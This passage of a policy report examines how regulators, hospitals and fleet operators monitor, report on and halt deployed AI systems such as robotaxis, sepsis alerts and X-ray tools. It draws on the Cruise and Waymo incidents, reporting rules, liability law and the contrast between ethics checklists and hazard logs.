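| US crash reporting order, severe crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user; for automated driving systems, also a tow-away | 5 days after the company receives notice | NHTSA |
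| US crash reporting order, lesser crashes of automated driving systems | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the following month | NHTSA |
| US vehicle defect law | The maker decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
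| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days | The same authority |
| EU AI Act | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | The same authority |
| EU device law | A serious public health threat | 2 days | National device authority |
| EU device law | A death or an unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | The same authority |
| EU device law | Any other serious incident | 15 days | The same authority |
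| US device law | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action | FDA |

The European deadlines are upper limits, and companies must report sooner if they establish a likely causal link. Medical device makers report injuries under device law only, and breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Vehicle makers report under vehicle law.

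The American crash order covers automated driving systems and the driver assistance systems that steer and brake under supervision. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The duty to report starts with an allegation, so a company cannot wait to verify the facts first. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, kept the order in its current form and stated that the agency plans to turn it into a regulation.

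NHTSA's order covers only crashes. Some commenters asked the agency to add near misses, but it declined because of the extra work for companies. The reports are therefore a lagging indicator of risk, since a company doesn't have to report a car that enters a construction zone but hits nobody.

UN Regulation No. 185, which could take effect in January 2027, has broader reporting duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance with reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences", the details of which are still under discussion. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, would count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. That would spare authorities many trivial reports. But the maker would usually do the analysis, and the frequency of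 a new problem can't yet be estimated reliably, so authorities should also receive a list of the problems that the maker judged acceptable.

### Setting a monitor

A monitor needs an indicator, a threshold, an owner and an action. The best indicators change before anyone gets hurt. One example is how often the shuttle's radar guard intervenes, because each intervention may mean that the learned driving software failed without causing harm.

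Suppose the guard normally intervenes four times a week across the fleet, and the maker sets the alarm to sound at ten interventions in a week. If interventions are independent, the normal rate would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the rate doubled to eight a week, the alarm would have a 28% chance of sounding each week and would take three or four weeks to sound on average. If the rate tripled, the weekly chance would be 76%. A lower threshold would catch a doubling sooner but cause more false alarms.

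| Part of the monitor | The shuttle |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Interventions by the radar guard per week, adjusted for distance driven |
| Threshold | Ten |
| Owner | The duty safety manager, with a named deputy at night |
| Action | Limit every shuttle to 30 km/h the same day, and review each intervention within three days |

The action should not require proof of a fault. Running the bus more slowly for three days does little harm, and the manager can lift the limit if the interventions turn out to have a new, harmless cause, such as a metal sign close to the road. Without an agreed action, the team is likely to spend those days arguing about whether the data are meaningful.

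### How long drift stays hidden

Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of performance as conditions move away from those in the training data. Take the tool that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and finds 92% of cases. A hospital installs new X-ray machines, and the tool's sensitivity falls. The maker wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly

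n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung and the hospital takes 100 a day, it sees one case a day:

| Sensitivity falls from 92% to | Confirmed cases needed | X-rays taken | Time at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 60 | 6,000 | 2 months |
| 88% | 324 | 32,400 | 11 months |
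| 90% | 1,221 | 122,100 | More than 3 years |

Detecting a fall to 88% takes 11 months, during which about 13 more patients with a collapsed lung would wait in the ordinary queue.

Pooling data from 20 hospitals would cut the detection time from 11 months to 16 days if all of them had the problem. If only one did, the pooled sensitivity would fall by 0.2 percentage points, and detecting that would take more than 15 years. The maker therefore has to analyse the results by hospital and type of machine as well as in total.

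These figures also assume that someone establishes the right answer for every X-ray, known as the ground truth, and sends it to the maker. Radiologists read every image, but somebody has to match their written reports with the tool's output. If staff do this for a quarter of the X-rays, the 11 months become three and a half years.

Checking mainly the X-rays that the tool flagged hides the cases it missed. Suppose the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 88%, and staff check every flagged X-ray but only one in ten of the others. Out of 100 X-rays that show the disease, staff will find the 88 that the tool flagged and about one of the 12 it missed, so the tool's sensitivity will appear to be about 99%. The maker can correct for this by counting each missed case that staff find ten times, but the estimate then depends heavily on one or two patients.

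Indicators that need no ground truth, such as the share of X-rays that the tool flags, are available the same day. Monitoring the flag rate would have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived, but it would not reveal this fall in sensitivity. With a specificity of 98%, the tool flags 2.90% of X-rays at the old sensitivity and 2.86% at the new one, a difference that ordinary variation would hide. A practical compromise is to watch the flag rate daily and have a radiologist check a random sample of X-rays, including ones the tool did not flag, after any change of equipment.

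### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran one of the two main driverless fleets in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

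The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. A stop intended to be safe can therefore be a hazard if the system is wrong about its situation. The European Commission requires a driverless vehicle that has been in an accident to aim to stop and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a manufacturer could easily read this as an instruction to move the vehicle to a better stopping place. The rule also needs to prohibit the vehicle from moving after a possible collision with a person until someone has checked where that person is.

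The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and played a video of the crash. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault alone might have led to a recall and a few weeks'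 pause. The missing information made the consequences far worse, because a regulator that cannot trust a company's account has no good basis for letting it keep operating.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway construction in 2026 show a company that noticed incidents quickly and still failed to fix them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out the first part of the chronology, and later reports supply the rest:

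| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has mitigations in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
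| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo changes its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
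| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls |

The DMV's order followed two incidents in particular, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the department noted that the restrictions and fixes after 18 May had not prevented a repeat.

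The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo's two November recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It has no final fix, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions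 or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo's internal monitoring worked well in May, when the company's committee restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents, without waiting for a regulator or a crash. The company was weaker at deciding when a fix had worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about two weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident to be confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen by 90%. It would have needed even longer in practice, because several cars entering the same closure count as one observation. Within three days of the 6 November update, three more cars entered closed lanes.

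Other Waymo fixes have had similar problems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars stopped for school buses but sometimes drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the software remedy failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. In a flooding recall this spring, Waymo relied on map changes and tighter weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA.

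None of this contradicts Waymo's low injury rate on city streets, and its crash comparison excludes freeways. But counts of past injuries are least useful for warning of danger to construction workers on foot beside fast traffic.

### What device reports leave out

Recalls of AI medical devices are fairly common and often come soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls.

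The link with validation is plausible but doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Many of these devices are scanners or monitors in which AI is only one part, and some recalls concerned hardware. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure to launch early might explain this, and so might larger sales, since more users find more faults.

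Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 1,000 adverse event reports in the FDA's database for more than 800 devices, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 25% might relate to the AI and that 35% contained too little information to tell.

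Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving a navigation system for sinus surgery after its maker added AI in 2021. Before then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that the AI was responsible. The FDA's database also does not record how many operations used the system, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports.

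A reporting system based on single events is also inherently poor at detecting drift. The X-ray tool misses eight cases in 100 when it works as specified, so no single miss looks like a malfunction, and a doctor has no reason to report it. EU device law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents. But that requirement can only work if someone counts the misses, and the FDA's database doesn't record how often each device was right.

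### Who may stop a system

California could act against Waymo within days because the company needs the state's permit to operate. NHTSA can order a recall only after it investigates and formally decides that a defect exists, so makers initiate nearly all vehicle recalls themselves. The FDA can order a recall of a device that would probably cause serious harm or death, but it too relies mostly on voluntary recalls. Under the AI Act, providers must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and national authorities can order them to do so.

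The California order is a good model in one way, because it covers only the conditions in which the hazard arose. A regulator that can only revoke a whole permit may wait too long to act, since revoking it would also end thousands of trips that are probably safer than the alternative. The Cruise suspension was broader, but it addressed a broader problem, the company's honesty.

The conditions for lifting the order are less satisfactory. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has to demonstrate "effective corrective actions" and that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither condition includes a numerical threshold. The DMV could require the cars to handle 300 varied closures on test tracks and freeways, with trained staff at the wheel, without entering a closed lane.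 By the rule of three, that would show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 100 such closures. Even that might be too lenient for a fleet that passes many closures every night, but both sides would know what the cars had to achieve.

### Working without the system

An organisation can promptly stop using a system only if it can manage without it. Waymo had an easy fallback because its cars could take slower streets. Stopping a whole fleet everywhere at once is harder. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do, and the backlog left some cars blocking intersections. A shuttle operator should therefore plan to withdraw vehicles in stages, each at a stop where passengers can get off.

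When a hospital stops using an AI tool, its staff usually have to take over the work. A clinic that had used AI to cut its radiologists' reading hours by 44%, the reduction in the MASAI trial, would need 79% more hours when it switched the AI off (1/0.56 ≈ 1.79). If it no longer has enough radiologists to cover those hours, it will be tempted to keep using a tool it has reason to distrust. To prepare, it could keep some of the freed hours in reserve, arrange cover from another hospital, or decide in advance which screenings it would postpone.

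### Does public reporting punish the open?

NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, after removing personal details and information that companies claim as confidential. Companies complain that publication penalises those that report most carefully. The complaint has some merit, because the data do not include how far each fleet has driven. If one company reports 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in 200,000, the first has ten times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. A news story based on the published counts would wrongly make the first company look more dangerous.

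NHTSA replies that the order is an early warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to collect mileage because of the extra burden, and said that it can ask for the figure when it investigates. The burden is a weak reason, since every operator of a driverless fleet knows its mileage and Waymo publishes its own. Confidentiality claims also make companies harder to compare. In 2025, Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo's were public, so readers could judge fault only in Waymo's crashes.

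Secrecy is a poor answer to these problems. Cruise lost far more by leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian than it would have lost by disclosing it. Outsiders have used public reports to check companies' claims, including Waymo's. A fairer system would publish a description of every injury crash, along with mileage, and allow very few redactions.

Near misses are different because a company can avoid reporting them by not looking for them. Aviation addresses this with a confidential scheme, run by NASA, that removes names from pilots' reports and gives pilots some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar scheme for driverless vehicles could have alerted other companies to the closed-lane problem in April. It should not replace the duty to report injuries, and it would need an exception for repeated hazards, because otherwise a company could report the same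 near miss again and again while keeping its vehicles on the road.

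## Duties of hospitals and fleet operators

Regulators approve a product for a general setting, and a hospital or bus company then uses it in a particular one. The sepsis alert could pass all its maker's tests and still do badly in a hospital whose laboratory closes at night. The Joint Commission (2025), which accredits American hospitals, warns that adding even an FDA-authorised tool to existing workflows can disrupt them and lead to errors.

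The maker of an AI system seldom has staff on site, so it cannot deal with problems there alone. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises the maker and the adopting organisation to agree who will monitor the model and who will manage changes to it. If a maker says it can do both without the hospital, the guidance recommends asking for clear evidence.

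### Going live with a sepsis alert

A hospital that buys the alert for its adult wards first compares its plans with the maker's instructions. If the maker did not test the alert on pregnant patients, the hospital should leave out the maternity ward, because pregnancy raises the normal heart rate and could set off false alarms. Under the AI Act, a hospital that gives a system a new purpose can also take on the provider's duties.

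The next step is a test on the hospital's own patients. An expert interviewed in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* calls this "nonnegotiable", because Epic's sepsis model showed that a vendor's good results may not carry over. The hospital could use last year's records to choose an alarm threshold, then run the alert silently until 50 patients have developed sepsis. It might decide beforehand to go live only if the alert catches at least 35 of them:

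| True sensitivity at this hospital | Chance of catching at least 35 of 50 | Chance of catching at least 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 10% | 2% |

If 2% of ward patients develop sepsis, the shorter test needs about 2,500 patients. A hospital with 15,000 adult ward patients a year would finish in two months, but one with 3,000 would need ten. Someone also has to read the patients' notes and decide who had sepsis. OR Manager (2025) reports that legal scholars at Harvard and Boston University doubt that smaller community hospitals have the resources for such work. Several small hospitals could share an analyst and a test plan. But each would need its own results, because the right alarm threshold can differ widely between sites, as it did for Epic's second model.

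The hospital then writes a local hazard log, a list of what could go wrong on its own wards and who must prevent it. The maker has its own log but cannot know when the nurses change shift. Some entries might be:

| Hazard | Local cause | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads an alert | It arrives during the 7 a.m. handover | It goes to a phone that the nurse in charge carries, and to a doctor after 15 minutes without a response | Ward manager |
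| The alert misses a patient who is getting worse | The laboratory runs no blood tests between midnight and 6 a.m. | The screen marks the score as incomplete, and a nurse scores the patient by hand | Laboratory manager |
| Staff treat the wrong patient | Two patients swapped beds, and the monitors still send readings under the old names | Nurses scan the wristband after every move | Ward manager |

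Training comes after the log because the log shows what each person must do. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article on the Joint Commission's advice, lists role-specific training. Nurses need to practise responding to alerts, and the IT team needs to learn to recognise a broken data feed. Agency nurses may arrive only an hour before their first shift, so the hospital should also put the essential instructions on the alert screen.

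The hospital should rehearse an outage before it comes to depend on the alert. Suppose a ward has 28 patients, and nurses must score each one by hand every four hours, taking three minutes per patient. That is 84 minutes of work every four hours, or about a third of one nurse's time. At least one drill should take place at night, because a drill on a quiet afternoon won't show whether a night shift of three nurses can spare that time. Staff should also practise the restart, since a system that has missed six hours of readings might sound dozens of alerts at once.

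Finally, the hospital names the people who can switch the alert off. The nurse in charge might have the power to silence it on one ward, and a senior clinician, or the site manager at night, the power to stop it everywhere. They should not need the supplier's permission, and they need a written rule for when to act, such as when a data feed has been down for an hour. Hospitals often give nobody responsibility for this sort of work. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that monitoring practices are poorly developed, although some staff had invented their own. One participant wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model's performance every three months.

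A company that takes the driverless shuttle to a new town can follow the same steps. Its hazard log might include a Saturday market that spills onto the road, or a hill where the winter sun shines straight into the camera. For its local test, it can run the route with a safety driver and no passengers, at the times of day and in the weather in which it plans to operate.

### Where the duties come from

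Article 26 of the AI Act sets the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, manage the input data and monitor the system. They must tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents, and Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must suspend use when a risk appears. The people who oversee the system also need the authority to do so, and a junior nurse who may not overrule an alert lacks it. For AI in medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

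Article 26 does not expressly require a local test, a hazard log or an outage drill. Its closest requirement is that deployers ensure the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital could probably comply without measuring how many of its sepsis cases the alert catches, so it should treat the article as a minimum.

England has asked more than this of organisations that deploy health software since 2009, under a standard called DCB0160. The current version, 3.2, dates from 2018. The organisation must assess the clinical risks of its own deployment and check that the maker has met the companion standard, DCB0129. The NHS advises against adopting a product that fails these standards. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160* explains that a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health professional, manages the hazard log and the safety case. The work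 continues until the system is retired, because each software update needs another review.

The standard's legal force is weaker than its wording suggests, because health bodies need only "have regard to" it, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since created powers to make such standards binding, including on IT suppliers, and future versions will probably be issued under them. NHS England also acknowledges that the current text does not adequately address AI. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with stricter rules for riskier products, and considered current compliance checks insufficient. The consultation on a revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

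The paperwork is heavy for a small practice, but much of it is the same everywhere. HSJ reports that 45 primary care networks in south-west England use shared DCB0160 templates, which grew out of the introduction of BRAVE AI, a tool that predicts patients' risks. Templates save time on common hazards, but they also make it easy to copy a hazard log without visiting the ward, so each site should have to record its own hazards as well.

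American hospitals mostly have guidance rather than binding rules. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommend a governance committee, validation on local patients and continuous monitoring. In 2026, the Joint Commission added a certification, but Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it is voluntary and does not validate individual products. A certificate is therefore some evidence of how a hospital governs AI, but very little evidence that a particular tool, such as a sepsis alert, works. The one binding duty is not to use AI tools that discriminate, which the hospital association AHA notes applies to providers that receive federal money. This is a good reason to break down local test results by sex and ethnic group.

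Fleet operators in the EU have fewer common rules. Article 26 of the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles, which are in Section B of the Act's list. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles define a "transport service operator" as whoever provides a transport service using these vehicles, but they mainly regulate the manufacturer. Each member state decides how to regulate the safety of local services. Germany, for example, requires an officially approved operating area and a technical supervisor who can switch off the driving system remotely.

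At EU level, the operator's tasks come mostly from the manufacturer's operating manual. If the manual requires the operator to cancel the service when ice is forecast, the operator has to settle some details before the first winter, such as which forecast to use and who decides at 5 a.m.

### Models that hospitals build for themselves

A hospital with its own data scientists may prefer to build a sepsis model from its own records. Such a model fits the local patients by design, but it may never have an outside reviewer.

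In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own medical device without a conformity assessment if it meets safety and quality requirements, does not operate on an industrial scale, and cannot meet its patients' needs with an equivalent product on the market. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* notes that the exemption also covers combining or modifying existing systems. The exemption may also take an AI device out of the AI Act's high-risk class, because that class depends on third-party assessment.

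One Belgian hospital used the exemption for a language model that works with patient records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that the hospital notified the national medicines agency and judged the system equivalent to a class IIa device. Before each update, staff test the new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on their own tasks. Selected clinicians then try it in real work for a fixed period and can reject it. The clinicians' trial is the more useful check because a model can do well on exam questions and still leave an allergy out of a summary.

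The European Commission's proposed reform of device law would loosen the exemption. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, explain that hospitals could transfer their devices to other hospitals for public health or patient health reasons, and could keep using them for ten years after an equivalent product came on sale. They see benefits for hospitals that want to invest in their own tools, but raise three objections. Every medical device serves patient health, so the health requirement would stop very few transfers, and a developer can make software "different" from a commercial product by adding a feature. The ten-year period could allow a model to stay in routine use for a long time without a notified body's oversight. A company could also supply software under a hospital's quality system and reach patients without undergoing its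 own assessment.

The last objection is the most serious, because the change would turn a hospital exemption into a route to market. A draft report in the European Parliament would also drop the public declaration that hospitals now make about their devices. That seems a mistake, since the declaration takes little effort and is one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a model exists.

American law is less clear. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) states that models developed inside hospitals often fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap* that health systems know some of their decision software does fall under FDA oversight, but ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue. The researchers propose that the software be publicly disclosed.

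### Gottlieb's proposal for a separate framework

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

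Pathologists have made a related argument. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) points out that many useful tools would never earn enough to pay for FDA clearance. It favours the existing framework for laboratory-developed tests, under which the laboratory validates the test locally and a pathologist takes responsibility. The article raised the concern that a new FDA rule would end this practice, but a federal court struck down the rule in March 2025.

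The main argument against a separate framework is that a patient's risk depends on what a model does, and a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous whoever wrote the software. A hospital that builds, tests and approves its own model has nobody to challenge it, and its researchers may have a career interest in the result. Special rules for academic centres would do little for community hospitals, and companies might use the centres to get around device law, as Freyer and colleagues fear in Europe.

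A separate framework could still improve on the current US system, in which many of these models get no outside review. It would need a public register, an independent check of the local test results, and a rule that the lighter treatment ends when the model is used outside the hospital that built it. Without that rule, dozens of other hospitals could adopt a model tested only on one hospital's patients, with no outside review.

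### Who pays when a product causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

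Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The maker remains liable for defects that arise after sale through its updates or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

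The directive does not cover a hospital's carelessness in using a sound product. National negligence law does, and the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier to prove for AI. If the sepsis alert missed a patient, the result would probably depend on the reason:

| What went wrong | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The software misread the unit of a blood test | The maker, even if it was careful |
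| The hospital retrained the model, and the new version missed the case | The hospital, as the maker of the modified product, if the change was substantial |
| The hospital used the alert on children, against the instructions | The hospital, for negligence |
| A nurse dismissed a correct alert without seeing the patient | The hospital as employer, and possibly the nurse |

If a defect and a hospital's mistake both contributed to the harm, the patient can still claim the full amount from the maker, which may then seek a share from the hospital. Claimants normally have three years to sue from when they learn of the harm, the defect and the maker's identity. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum retention period under the AI Act, may therefore destroy evidence it needs to defend itself.

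Hospitals that build their own models may also face strict liability. In *Veedfald*, a Danish case from 2001, a defective flushing fluid made by a hospital pharmacy left a donor kidney unusable. The EU's Court of Justice held that product liability applied even though the hospital did not sell the fluid and public funds paid for the treatment. The new directive also counts a person who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. An exemption from conformity assessment does not protect a hospital from such a claim.

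Vaidya reports that provider groups in the United States want developers held responsible for generative AI devices. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes a March 2026 discussion draft in Congress that would do so only in part. Developers would have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but a hospital that "substantially" modified a system could also count as a developer. If both contributed to the harm, a patient could recover full damages from either.

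### Drivers and the companies behind them

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person to the company. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. The company, called the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information.

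Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. The insurer can limit what it owes an insured owner who altered the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety, so a fleet operator needs to record which software version each vehicle has.

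The protection from prosecution applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A safety driver in a test car, like the one in Tempe, would still be responsible for the driving. Anyone using a driver assistance system would also be responsible, even if the system's name suggests that the car drives itself.

### Doctors who follow or ignore the advice

Doctors have no comparable immunity. Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a competent colleague would have, and following the software's recommendation is not a complete defense. Courts have decided few cases about AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors.

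In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected a computer's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give the standard treatment. Doctors who rejected advice to depart from standard treatment got no similar benefit.

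Missing a diagnosis looks worse when an AI has correctly flagged it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it.

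These were short written cases without lawyers or a real jury's deliberation, so the percentages may not hold in court. But they suggest that a radiologist has a legal reason to act on every flag, including the many false ones, and patients would then get unnecessary scans and treatment. In the brain bleed case, fewer participants sided with the patient once they knew how often the AI's flags were wrong. A hospital that has tested the system on its own patients has that figure and can keep it on file with the doctor's reason for overruling a flag.

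## How safety requirements differ from AI ethics checklists

A hospital or bus company that buys an AI system often has to complete both an ethics checklist and a hazard log. Both deal with harm, and the same manager may sign them. But a completed checklist does not show that anyone has controlled a particular hazard, so an organisation that confuses the two may believe it has a safeguard that does not exist.

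### The EU's assessment list

The best-known European example is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The list is meant to help organisations apply seven requirements for "trustworthy AI": human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. On its web page of the same name, the Commission describes the list as a "dynamic checklist" and reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot.

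Most checklist items are yes-or-no questions. One is whether the organisation ensured a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. Another is "Did you take measures to counteract de-skilling risks?" A hospital that ran a one-hour seminar could answer yes to that, and so could a hospital that measured every doctor's detection rate without AI twice a year.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes its list as a self-assessment tool, does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements, and lets organisations pick the items they consider relevant. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was voluntary and had no certification scheme. This flexibility is reasonable for a document meant to suit both recruitment software and robots.

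Some items on the list come close to safety engineering. They cover whether the organisation has defined risk metrics for each use, planned a backup system and tested its fallback plans. A maker that answered them in full would have started its hazard analysis. The glossary also includes the rule that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs. Most safety engineers would accept this rule, but the list leaves the organisation to decide how much testing to do.

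### Six points of comparison

The question about a stop button can be set beside the requirement, worked out earlier for the driverless shuttle, to avoid a car that cuts in:

| | Stop button question | Cut-in requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a hazard | None; the question is the same for any AI system | The shuttle is too close to another road user for its speed |
| Measure | Yes or no | Time to collision above 3.63 seconds at a speed difference of 60 km/h |
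| Evidence | Whatever the organisation considers enough | Track tests and simulations just above the threshold |
| Judge | The organisation itself | The maker, then the approval authority |
| Result of failure | Nothing follows automatically | No approval until the maker changes the design or the operating limits |
| After release | The organisation may repeat the assessment | The maker must monitor the shuttle and report safety problems |

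The biggest practical difference between safety requirements and ethics checklists is probably what happens when a system fails them. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that much AI governance is "observational", meaning that it produces metrics, audits and dashboards but doesn't determine whether a system may stay in use. Alsayed is affiliated with an AI assurance business and supports the claim about common practice more with argument than with measurement. The distinction is still useful because a dashboard only protects people if someone is required to act on it.

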